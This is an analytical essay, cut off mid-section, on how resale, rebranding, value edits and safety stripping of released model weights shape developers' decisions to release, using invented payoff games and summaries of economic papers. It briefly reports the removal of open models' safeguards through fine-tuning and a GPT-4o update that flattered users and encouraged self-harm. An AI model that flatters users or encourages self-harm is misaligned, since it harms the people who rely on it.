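# How downstream modification of released weights shapes developers' incentives to release

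## Released weights, what others do with them, and what would count as a response

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Once the developer, the organization that trained it, puts the parameters online, other people can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, rename it or sell access to it. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have released models this way. A developer can also keep the parameters on private servers and let people use the model only through an app or a paid connection, as American companies generally do with their strongest systems. What other people do with released models can make release look more or less attractive to developers. Whether developers actually release, restrict or withhold their models for that reason is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as evidence of a response.

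### What a developer hands over

A model's parameters, usually called weights, are numbers. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them during training as the model takes in vast amounts of text, until it can predict text and eventually write it. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so whoever has them can run the model without its maker. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a 1.56-terabyte package, according to the blog Interconnected. Anyone can copy it, but few people own machines that could run it, so most users of a model this size will depend on a host, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and charges for access. License texts call that business "model as a service".

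An open-weight release usually includes less than an open-source one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and that some, including Meta, attach restrictive licenses. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore define an open model only by the wide availability of its weights, regardless of what else the developer withholds or what conditions it sets. Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow nearly any use, modification or resale. Other licenses contain an attribution clause, which requires products built on the model to display its name, or a revenue threshold, which applies a condition only to companies or products earning more than a stated sum.

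A modifier (anyone who changes, renames or resells a released model) does not have to repeat the original training. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, costs a small fraction of that, and the modifier can put the resulting derivative model online as easily as the developer did the original. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can weaken safeguards that way too. However, the developer runs that fine-tuning on its own terms and can cut the customer off.

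### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

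The difference is who holds the copies. Users of a closed model all reach it through servers that the developer or its partners control, so a fix reaches everyone at once. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. The developer can also ask websites to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle to casual misusers but not to determined ones, who can find a copy on another site or a private disk. Copies also spread fast. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again. Vetting downloaders in advance may not work either. Kapoor and colleagues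 cite Meta's first LLaMA model, whose restrictions on who could have the weights proved unenforceable in March 2023.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese developer Z.AI with the safety organization Concordia AI, calls release "one-directional". A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterward. A developer unsure how modifiers will behave therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still publish later. Once it has published, it can only change how it releases later models, so if modifiers' treatment of one model changes its mind, the effect will mostly appear in how it releases the next one.

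### What modifiers do

A value edit changes what a model favors, says or refuses on moral or political matters. The search company Perplexity made one when it retrained R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to remove what it called Chinese Communist Party censorship. *R1 1776*, Perplexity's page documenting the edited model, reports that its mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with the original's. A modifier can apparently change how a model responds on political topics without making it less capable.

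Safety stripping removes a model's trained refusals or other safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Whether removing a refusal counts as safety stripping or a value edit depends on the subject of the refusal, and the boundary is not sharp. Perplexity made a value edit when it removed refusals to discuss Chinese politics, while removing a refusal to help with a weapon is safety stripping. A government that wants the political refusals might well call them safeguards too.

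Rebranding means offering a released model or its derivative under another name, with or without credit. For instance, Fortune (2026) reported that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. A rebranded model may be heavily retrained or not retrained at all. The effect on the developer depends on whether customers learn whose model they are using.

A company can download someone else's model, run it without changing the weights and charge customers for access. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, citing Reuters, described early talks in which Moonshot sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would make from hosting its model.

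### How these acts reach the developer

Hosts can hurt a developer most directly by taking sales, since their customers might otherwise have paid the developer. But a host takes a sale only if the developer could have served that customer. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets such a company use hardware other firms have already built while still selling its own subscriptions and access. For a developer short of chips, hosts may bring in users it would have had to turn away, and the 30% request looks like an attempt to be paid for those users too.

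Adoption can pay in other ways. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an industry analyst's essay, observes that Nvidia can recover the cost of an open model by selling hardware, and IBM by selling consulting and software. A host that runs Nvidia's Nemotron on Nvidia chips is Nvidia's customer, while the same host running Kimi K3 partly competes with its developer, Moonshot. Developers have less reason to expect free improvements from others' modifications. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models generally do not receive the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers collect, and that heavy customization splits usage among many versions. Merging separately trained models might recover some of the benefit. Otherwise, developers learn from the people who modify their models mainly when those people publish their work.

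A developer's reputation can suffer even when nobody means harm. In April 2026 Ryan Lee of the Chinese developer MiniMax said the company kept finding its model's name on hosted copies that performed noticeably worse than the version it had released. Some hosts had compressed the weights too far, and some seemed to be serving a different model altogether. Users who tried these copies thought less of MiniMax, and Lee wrote, "We get the reputational bill." When a host or modifier uses a new name instead, the original developer avoids blame if the derivative is bad but also gets no credit if it is good.

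Legal exposure is harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues add that such models often pass between many parties in several jurisdictions, which makes responsibility even less clear. Developers commonly disclaim liability in their licenses, as MiniMax does, but these disclaimers are addressed to people who accept the license, and someone injured by a modified model may never have seen it.

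Finally, a developer may simply not want its work to hurt people. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues write that a capable team usually strips the safeguards once and publishes the result for ordinary users to download, so the harm does not depend on many people having the skill to retrain a model.

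How much such harm matters to a developer depends on what it thinks would happen anyway. Kapoor and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. By that measure, a developer prevents rather little harm by withholding its weights if rivals have already published equally capable ones, so each release by someone else weakens its incentive to hold back. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can still add up to a large one.

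### Anticipation, reaction and coincidence

Suppose a developer tightens its license a month after other companies begin reselling its model. From this event alone, the public can't tell whether the developer expected resale from the start and had already drafted the new terms, was surprised by the resale and reacted to it, or needed money and would have tightened the license even if nobody had resold the model.

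Game theorists usually assume that developers anticipate modification. They solve a game by backward induction, working out the last mover's best choice first and then the earlier movers' choices given it, so a developer decides on release already knowing what modifiers will do. Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this as a safety practice. They say a developer should judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced modifier could make from it, and should publish the full weights only if the risk is also acceptable for "uncensored" and maliciously fine-tuned variants. Their example is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access followed, and the weights came out last, after safety evaluations were complete. The company cited dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities can help both attackers and defenders. This looks like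 anticipation, but Z.AI employees helped write the account, and dual-use concerns would justify the same caution about a model that nobody modifies. OpenAI's practice with gpt-oss bears more directly on modification, because the company adversarially fine-tuned the model itself and reported the results.

Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech synthesis model, on August 25, 2025 and removed the code on September 5 after discovering uses "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the news log of *VibeVoice* (Microsoft, 2025). When it released a smaller speech model in the same family that December, it supplied the voices in a fixed format, citing deepfake risks and faster response, and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. The short interval, the explanation given with the removal, and the later restriction on the feature an impersonator would need all indicate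 that Microsoft was reacting to misuse. People can misuse a speech model without modifying it, though, so the case shows that a developer can react to downstream conduct but doesn't show that modification provokes such a reaction. The withdrawal was also incomplete, because a re-uploaded copy of *VibeVoice* went up on Hugging Face. With the December restriction, Microsoft was both reacting to the earlier misuse and anticipating more, and much of the industry's foresight probably comes about this way.

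MiniMax is a less clear case. Its license for the M2.7 model, which Lee was defending, forbids commercial use without written permission, and Lee gave the badly run hosted copies as the reason. But Lee also spoke of "business sustainability" and of colleagues who had opposed releasing the model at all. MiniMax had listed its shares in Hong Kong that January, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), and a newly listed company has its own reasons to want revenue. The damage to its name may have been a real motive, but it does not explain a ban that also covers careful hosts and any firm that fine-tunes the model for a commercial product. Several users replied to MiniMax that enforcing its trademark would deal with the poor copies and leave everyone else alone.

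Four kinds of evidence help to separate these possibilities, and timing is the easiest to get. A change that came before the act cannot be a reaction to it. A change soon afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems, because other events in the same weeks could also explain it. RedMonk recounts that, less than a week after Kimi K3's release, senior American officials floated a ban on US companies using Chinese models. The same essay suggests poor economics as a possible cause of tighter licenses, and it attributes some of the American companies' reluctance to publish weights to a fear of distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. A Chinese developer that changed its terms that autumn could have done so for any of several reasons.

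A developer's stated reasons count for more if it gave them before the event, since a company that has already changed its terms will prefer an explanation that flatters it. The scope of the terms is harder to misrepresent. For example, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. The license is plainly about selling access and would do nothing to stop someone from editing the model's values.

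The remaining check is to look for developers who faced the same downstream act, such as resale, but did not change how they release models. RedMonk notes that Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3, while Alibaba loosened its own by putting a mid-sized version of its formerly closed Qwen 3.8-Max under the Apache license. If resale alone drove license terms, both companies should have changed theirs in the same direction. But Alibaba kept commercial restrictions on the largest version, and its models support a cloud business, which Moonshot lacks. These differences between the companies and the models weaken the comparison.

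Even a well-matched comparison cannot always show whether a developer foresaw that others would remove its model's safeguards. A developer that foresaw this and accepted it will do nothing when the modified versions appear, and so will a developer that never cared. A developer that foresaw it and withheld the weights leaves no derivative models to study. To distinguish foresight from indifference, researchers need to check whether, before release, the developer tested modified versions, paid to filter its training data, or delayed releasing the weights while it found out what others could do with them.

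## The release decision as a game, with worked numbers

A developer that foresees modification in effect solves a small game before it releases the weights. The numbers in the game below are made up, and stand for money, reputation and whatever else the developer cares about. They help show at what point a given kind of modification would change the decision to release, and which modifications a license can deter.

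### Resale, with and without a license

The developer moves first. It either keeps its model closed, for a payoff of 10, or publishes the weights, for a payoff of 14. A host then decides whether to resell access. If it does, the host earns 5 and the developer loses 6, because some of its customers leave.

Backward induction starts with the host. Once the weights are public, the host earns 5 by reselling and nothing by holding back, so it resells. The developer anticipates this, compares 10 for staying closed with 14 − 6 = 8 for releasing, and withholds the model. An outsider would see no resale, even though the prospect of resale is the only reason the weights stayed private.

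Suppose the developer writes a license that charges hosts a fee of 3 and sets a penalty of 12 for hosting without paying. Let q be the chance that it catches a breach and collects the penalty. A host that pays the fee keeps 5 − 3 = 2, while a host that breaches the license expects 5 − 12q. Paying is at least as good when 12q is at least 3, so q must be at least 0.25. The host still takes as many customers as before, but its fee offsets part of the developer's loss. The developer therefore earns 14 − 6 + 3 = 11 by releasing, compared with 10 by withholding, so it releases.

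If enforcement is weaker than that, the developer can try a lower fee. It needs at least 2 from the host to make release worthwhile, and the host will pay 2 as long as q is at least 2/12 (about 0.17). Below that no fee works, assuming legal costs consume any penalty the developer collects. Doubling the penalty would halve the required q, but only if the host can pay and the developer is willing to sue. A host that expects the developer not to sue will treat q as close to zero. Enforcement is probably strong enough against a large cloud company, which advertises the models it hosts and can afford damages. It is much less likely to be strong enough against a small host abroad that serves the model under another name.

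Economists studied license terms well before anyone attached them to weights. Lerner and Tirole, in *The Scope of Open Source Licensing* (2005), modeled a software owner who can keep a program proprietary, for a payoff of V, or open it under a license of restrictiveness c. The owner opens the program if

$$\max_c \; p(c)\,[a + c + \beta\pi(c)] \ge V$$

Here a is the project's appeal, p(c) is the chance that outside programmers join, π(c) is the profit from related products, and β is the weight the owner puts on profit. A restrictive license lowers that profit but can attract programmers by protecting them from "hijacking", in which a company adds proprietary code to the shared program and keeps the result private.

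V corresponds to the 10 in the release game, and it is lower for a program that lags behind its competitors. Companies told Lerner and Tirole that they often opened projects because those projects were lagging. A developer whose closed model would earn only 7 will likewise release it to earn 8, even with no fee and with hosts reselling freely. Weak competitors should therefore release more than strong ones regardless of what modifiers do, and comparisons between developers have to account for this.

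The part about attracting programmers applies less well to released weights. People who fine-tune a model seldom send anything back to its developer, so the developer has less reason to attract them with license terms. Lerner and Tirole tested their licensing model on nearly 40,000 projects and found, as they had expected, that restrictive licenses were more common in programs for end users, such as games, than in tools for programmers. The article's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether restrictive licenses attract more or fewer contributors.

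### Safety stripping and the harm term

Someone who strips a model's safeguards and posts the result under a pseudonym pays no fee, and the developer has nobody to collect a penalty from. With q at zero, the expected penalty is zero whether the license sets the penalty at 12 or 12,000. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer may never learn what happened.

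The developer therefore has to treat stripping as a cost of release. Suppose that cost is 5m, where m is the marginal risk, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the model gives misusers that they could not get elsewhere. With the license fee in place, the payoff from release is 11 − 5m, and the payoff from withholding is 10. The developer releases if m is below 0.2 and withholds if it is above. For example, release yields 10.5 when m is 0.1, but only 6 when m is 1.

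The 5 is the harm as the developer counts it. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) writes a private laboratory's payoff as profit minus χJ, where J is the total harm and χ is the share the laboratory treats as its own. The 5 could therefore be a harm of 5 counted in full or a harm of 50 of which the developer counts a tenth. In the second case, the developer may release a model that does far more damage than the release is worth. A developer may also withhold a model that would be worth releasing, because staying closed protects subscription income, usage data and control over the platform. Commey notes that these private benefits remain even when withholding adds nothing to security.

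A single model can also have different values of m for different kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but considerable risk in making sexual images of people without their consent, because users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. Their judgment about software flaws predates much more capable models. They also warned that marginal risk alone cannot settle a release decision, since it leaves out the benefits of releasing. The game includes those benefits, but only as a number someone chose.

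Marginal risk also depends on who the misuser is. In Commey's model, release matters to an attacker only if the attacker would otherwise lack a comparable model. At Commey's illustrative rates, the probability that a well-resourced attacker would still lack one after a year is 0.39. For an opportunist with no other source, it is close to 1. This gives developers a reason to include safeguards even if experts can strip them, because they may still stop casual misusers. In Commey's baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That seems optimistic if, as Tse and colleagues describe, one capable team strips the safeguards from a model and publishes the result for everyone else.

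### A rival that releases

Suppose a rival has already released a similar model. Customers can now get something comparable for free, so the payoff from staying closed falls from 10 to 6. The payoff from release also falls. A host that can run the rival's model for nothing won't pay 3 for this one, which takes the developer back to 8, and sharing users with the rival subtracts another 1. The harm term is close to zero because anyone who wants a stripped model can already strip the rival's. Release therefore yields 7 against 6, so the developer releases even though it expects hosts to resell the model without paying and users to strip it.

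The rival faces the same choice. If both stay closed, each earns 10. If only one releases, it earns 8 and the other earns 6. If both release, each earns 7. Both staying closed is stable, since a developer that released alone would drop from 10 to 8. Both releasing is also stable, since a developer that stayed closed alone would earn 6 instead of 7. The developers would prefer the closed outcome, but a single release, perhaps by a newcomer with little to lose, is enough to make release the better choice for the others. Since nobody can recall published weights, the developers cannot then return to the closed outcome for that generation of models.

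Makers of embedded computer components went through something similar. They traditionally kept secret the source code of their drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a component. For *The emergence of openness* (2014), Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy interviewed 16 component makers and customers and then surveyed the industry. Customers began asking for driver code once the open-source system Linux reached this market. Some makers discovered that publishing it was good for business, and they began to compete partly on openness. Henkel and colleagues call this selective revealing, in which a company gives up secrecy and legal rights over part of its work after weighing the commercial pros and cons. The company usually cannot reverse the step. In an earlier formal model, Henkel showed that companies needing complementary technologies may reveal them voluntarily in equilibrium.

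Some of this literature is weaker evidence that companies freely chose to disclose their code. Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (sample of 268) describes companies contributing embedded Linux code "without being obliged to do so". Henkel and colleagues later wrote that most respondents in that line of work did have to disclose their code and could choose only when to do it. The driver makers had no such obligation, but their drivers posed little danger to the public, so the comparison covers only the commercial side of releasing weights.

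The game also leaves out selective release, in which a developer publishes a smaller model and keeps its best one closed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Published games about fine-tuning, such as the one in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), let the developer choose how open to be, not just whether to release.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers with similar models will disagree about how much harm release would do. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants only the common good, but estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The group therefore acts on its highest estimate, which tends to be too high. If the true value is −1 and the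 errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should estimate the step's value as if everyone else had judged it a bad idea, since their own decision matters only in that case. In their example, this means acting only on an estimate above 0.54 when there are two people and above 1 when there are four. A developer following this advice would want a wider margin of safety if several others could release a similar model and had chosen not to. A mistaken release matters even more in the game with a rival, because it gives the other developers a reason to follow.

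*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in any group of agents, when agents who know they are fallible can allow for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a historical objection. It cites Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that past mavericks may have done more good than harm, but reply that people may simply remember the successes better. The model is also harder to apply to AI developers because it assumes that everyone wants the common good, while a developer that releases for profit may have estimated the harm correctly and not cared enough.

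### Waiting to find out

A developer may not know how modifiers will use its model. Suppose that, compared with staying closed, release lowers the developer's payoff by 15 if modifiers cause harm, which has probability 0.2, and raises it by 5 otherwise. Releasing now has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1. If the developer can first learn whether modifiers will cause harm, it will release only if they won't. With a discount factor of 0.9 for the delay, waiting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. Waiting is therefore better by 2.6, even though releasing now has a positive expected payoff.

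The advantage exists because release is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the model when harm appeared, limiting the loss to 2, releasing at once would also be worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. Economists call the right to decide later a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the idea to companies adopting AI, gives the standard result that a company facing an irreversible investment and an uncertain payoff should generally demand more than a positive expected return before it commits.

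Waiting helps, however, only if the developer learns something from it. If it merely keeps the weights on its servers for six months, it learns little about what modifiers would do with them, because no modifier has them. To learn more, it could fine-tune the model adversarially itself or watch what people do to comparable models. If these methods detect the bad case half the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × (4 − 1.5) = 2.25. If they detect nothing, waiting is worth 0.9, which is less than releasing now. The delay also has no option value if the developer will publish at the end of it regardless of what it learns.

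The discount may not capture everything a developer loses by waiting. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, on cybersecurity tests, leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. A leading developer that waits half a year may therefore find similar weights already public. Its own release would then do less additional harm, but the developer would also gain less from it. In the example, waiting remains the better choice until the delay cuts the gain in the good case from 5 to about 1.4.

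The effects of delay are sometimes hard to undo. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) analyzes this problem for climate policy, where emissions accumulate while the planner is still learning, so acting early can be the cautious choice. A developer whose users are settling permanently on a rival's model is in a similar position.

Staged release is an option between releasing and waiting. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommends it, and OpenAI used it for GPT-2. One version gives defenders early access. In 80% to 95% of simulated draws in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), depending on the model being released, a laboratory did better by giving defenders a head start than by releasing to everyone at once. But a head start is useful only if defenders are quick. Commey calculates that if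 defenders take an average of two years to put a model to use, and attackers take an average of three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of protecting a given defender in time.

### Modifiers who want the next model

Modifiers also lose if developers stop releasing weights. If a modifier gains 4 by breaking the license now and would lose 20 if releases stopped, breaking the license leaves it better off unless that raises the chance that releases stop by at least 4/20, or 0.2. A cloud company responsible for most of the unpaid resale might well have that much influence, but a single hobbyist does not.

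Suppose 1,000 hobbyists would each raise the chance by 0.0005 if they broke the license. Each would gain 4 and add only 0.01 to their own expected loss, so they all break it. Together they raise the chance to 0.5, which gives each of them an expected loss of 10, more than the 4 they gain. They would all be better off if everyone complied.

Even a large host will comply with the license only if it believes that the developer would otherwise stop releasing weights. When a rival's weights are already public, stopping would cut the developer's payoff from 7 to 6, so the host has little reason to expect it. The rival's model also reduces the host's loss if the developer does stop. If that loss falls from 20 to 5, the host gains by breaking the license unless doing so raises the chance of stopping by at least 0.8. Competition between open developers therefore weakens their only informal sanction,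 the threat to stop releasing.

### Predictions, and a model that fits everything

If developers reason roughly this way, unpaid resale by large, identifiable companies should lead them to charge fees or require separate agreements more often than to withhold weights, and the terms should target companies they could realistically sue. Safety stripping should have little effect on fees. A developer that cares about it would take precautions before release or withhold the weights. Safety stripping should matter most to developers whose models are well ahead of every open alternative, because releasing those models adds the most risk.

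Value edits should change release decisions least. Retraining a model to give different political answers does not by itself take customers from the developer, and many developers would not count the new answers as harm. Such an edit affects the developer's payoff only if the developer, or a government it answers to, objects to the edit.

Delays are harder to interpret. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) derives quiet periods before major AI product launches from companies' efforts to manage their reputations, in a model with no modifiers. Silence before a release is therefore poor evidence that a developer is worried about modification. A developer using the option to wait would also run tests during the delay and sometimes decide against releasing.

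A more general problem is that these games can explain whatever a developer does with its license. If the developer tightens the license after hosts resell its model, the license game explains the change. If it loosens the license, the game with a rival explains that, and if it does nothing, enforcement may have been hopeless. Sutton (1990) raised this worry about game theory in economics in the title *Explaining everything, explaining nothing?*. Postrel (1991), in *Burning your britches behind you*, showed that a simple signaling model could justify bank presidents setting their trousers on fire in public. He did not think this discredited game theory, which he regarded as a set of tools for imposing logical discipline on stories.

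That is a fair defense of the tools, but it doesn't help explain a particular release. Commey's results show how much depends on the chosen inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards were the best policy for society in 43.6% and permanently controlled access in 18.3%. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the input ranges and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them.

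To explain a release decision with the game, researchers would have to estimate the game's inputs before looking at what the developer did. They can often find out how much the developer earned from closed models, how many comparable open models existed on the release date and whether a host had assets worth suing for. They mostly have to guess what share of the harm the developer counts as its own, so testing the direction of an effect is safer than testing its size. Among developers with similar revenue and similar open competition, those that face more unpaid resale by large hosts should more often add fees or withhold weights. If they don't, resale is probably not driving the decision.

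## What published economic models predict

Economists and computer scientists have published several games between a developer and the companies that build on its model. In most of them, the modifier improves the model and the developer shares in the gain, unlike in the resale game above, where the developer loses customers when other people use the weights. The developer may still keep its model closed in these published games, but only because closed access earns more or openness would help a competitor.

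### Paying a modifier to improve the model

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe a developer and an adapter, meaning a modifier that turns a general-purpose model into a product for a particular market. The two first bargain over δ, the share of the product's revenue that will go to the developer. The developer then pays to bring the model to performance level α₀. Finally, the adapter pays to raise performance to α₁, which cannot be lower than α₀. If revenue equals final performance, the payoffs are

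$$U_{\text{developer}} = \delta\alpha_1 - \phi_0(\alpha_0), \qquad U_{\text{adapter}} = (1-\delta)\alpha_1 - \phi_1(\alpha_1;\alpha_0)$$

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the two companies' costs. If they fail to agree on δ, both get nothing. The adapter's bargaining power comes from this threat to walk away.

Backward induction solves for the adapter's choice first, then the developer's. Suppose each company's cost is the square of the performance it adds, multiplied by c₀ for the developer and c₁ for the adapter. If the developer's share of revenue is δ, it adds δ/(2c₀) and the adapter adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁), so each adds more when it keeps more of the revenue. A developer that could dictate the terms might therefore still leave some revenue to the adapter. Take c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.25, so that the same improvement costs the adapter a quarter as much. If the developer keeps all the revenue, the adapter adds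 nothing, performance is 0.5, and the developer earns 0.25 after costs. If the developer keeps four sevenths, performance rises to 1.14 and it earns 0.57 after costs. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets other companies write iPhone apps and takes a share of what they earn.

With other cost functions, not every adapter improves the model. Contributors invest in improving it before selling their product, free-riders sell the model as they received it, and abstainers stay out. Two tests usually identify an adapter's type. The first is whether its share of revenue from the unimproved model would cover its fixed costs, and the second is whether a small initial improvement would add more to its revenue than to its costs. An adapter that passes both contributes, one that passes only the first free-rides, and one that fails both abstains. An adapter that passes only the second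 contributes only if a larger investment would make the product profitable.

In this game, a free-rider is a customer that does no extra work but still pays the developer its agreed share. The host in the resale game is similar in that it resells an unchanged copy, but it pays the developer nothing unless a license requires it to.

### Which developers open their models

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, take the developer's performance level as given and let it choose how open to be. Openness, written ω, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 every component is public and anyone may use it for anything. Values near 0 describe a closed commercial service, and exactly 0 means no release at all. The companies bargain over δ, the developer chooses ω, and the adapter then improves the model. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is

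$$U = [\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)]\,\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega)$$

The bracket shows what the developer trades. As openness rises, it gives up its share of revenue, δ, and gains a reputational return, ε. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, including the management of safety risks. The last term is the cost of running the model for customers, which passes to the adapter as openness rises. The adapter's best response is

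$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\omega\,[1 - \delta(1-\omega) - c\omega]$$

Suppose the revenue share is fixed at 0.5, the operating cost c is 0.1 and the reputational return is 0.8. If a model with initial performance α₀ is fully open, the adapter adds 0.45 and the developer earns 0.8(α₀ + 0.45) − α₀, or 0.36 − 0.2α₀. If the model is almost closed, the adapter adds next to nothing and the developer earns 0.4α₀. For a weak model with initial performance 0.2, the developer earns 0.32 if it is open and 0.08 if it is almost closed. For a strong model with initial performance 2.0, the payoffs are −0.04 and 0.8. The two payoffs are equal when initial performance is 0.6, so the developer opens models below that level and closes models above it. Partial openness is never best with these numbers. For example, at ω = 0.5 the developer earns 0.125 from the weak model and 0.305 from the strong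 one.

When the companies bargain over the revenue share instead, partial openness can be the developer's best choice. A developer with a weak model and little to gain in reputation may secure nearly all the revenue, then open the model partway so that the adapter can afford to improve it.

The prediction that strong models stay closed depends heavily on the assumed cost of opening them. In the formula, each extra unit of initial performance adds 0.8 to an open developer's reputational return but 1 to its release costs. If release costs were only 0.4 per unit, full openness would beat closed access at every performance level. Uploading a file is cheap, so the cost would have to come mainly from testing and safety work. Qiu and colleagues do not measure this cost. They compare their predictions with real releases and find that closed models have stayed ahead of open ones, but their data list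 Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as closed even though both companies published the weights.

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (general-purpose technologies), predicts the same pattern without assuming a release cost. In the paper, a technology company owns a fraction m of the software applications that could use a language model. It has a model at least as good as the best open one, and in each period it decides whether to publish the model permanently or keep it closed for another period. If it publishes, everyone who uses the model helps to improve it, and the company's own applications benefit. If it keeps the model closed, it can sell access to other companies and still publish later, but the model improves only through the company's own work.

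The company publishes its weights if its quality lead over the best open model is below some threshold, and otherwise stays closed. Paid access earns a lot when the lead is large but little when it is small, because customers then have a free alternative that is nearly as good. A company that plans to stay closed charges less than the price that would maximize its immediate revenue, because outsiders who don't buy access will use the open rival and improve it in the process.

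In Habibi's calculations, willingness to publish also follows an inverted U in company size, and is highest for companies with a middling share of applications. In a simplified version, outside improvement is worth m(1 − m) to a company with a share m of applications, because the other 1 − m of the market does the improving and the company benefits on its own m. If closed access earns the company 0.2(1 − m), its net gain from publishing is (m − 0.2)(1 − m). That is −0.09 for a company with a tenth of the applications, 0.16 for one with six tenths and 0.07 for one with nine tenths. The small company has too few products to benefit, while the largest would be doing nearly all the improvement itself.

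Habibi finds the inverted U by solving the model numerically, not by a general proof, and warns against taking the parameter values literally. Language models have uses across the whole economy, so even a very large technology company probably owns a modest share of the applications. The theory therefore suggests that such companies should often be willing to publish. It also suggests that a company slightly ahead gains from a productive open community, while one far ahead would prefer a weaker community and might lobby for rules that slow it down.

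In Habibi's theory, a company keeps even a marginally better model closed when outsiders contribute little enough. Developers of open models see little of what their users learn, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, so the contribution may well be small. If it is, this theory can't explain why companies release weights, and another motive, such as weak demand for a closed product, must be the main one.

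The release game with invented payoffs also predicted that weaker competitors would release more, in a case where the developer expected resale without payment. Three different accounts of modification therefore lead to the same prediction about quality. If leading models do tend to stay closed, that pattern won't be enough to tell whether developers hope for improvements, fear resale or ignore modifiers.

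### Losing a customer to a rival model

Openness can also help a developer's customers leave. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) models an established developer that serves one adapter for a period before a rival model arrives. The developer first sets a high or a low fee per unit of use and chooses how open to be. Openness lowers the adapter's cost of building a good product. The adapter then chooses how much effort to put in, and usage of the product equals that effort. In the second period, the rival offers its model at the low fee, and the adapter either stays or switches.

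Two kinds of knowledge affect that choice. The adapter has learned how the first model behaves, which makes it cheaper to keep using that model. But whatever the developer published, such as configurations and adaptation tools, also makes it cheaper to adapt the rival's. If k measures how much the adapter learns per unit of use, it stays when

$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1$$

The developer earns its fee on first-period usage and, if the adapter stays, the low fee on second-period usage. Xu and colleagues show that the developer needs to consider only three strategies. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee and opens the model fully, earning as much as possible in the first period and accepting that the adapter will then leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but limits openness enough that the adapter stays. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee so that the adapter uses the model more, learns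 more about it and stays even though the developer has published more.

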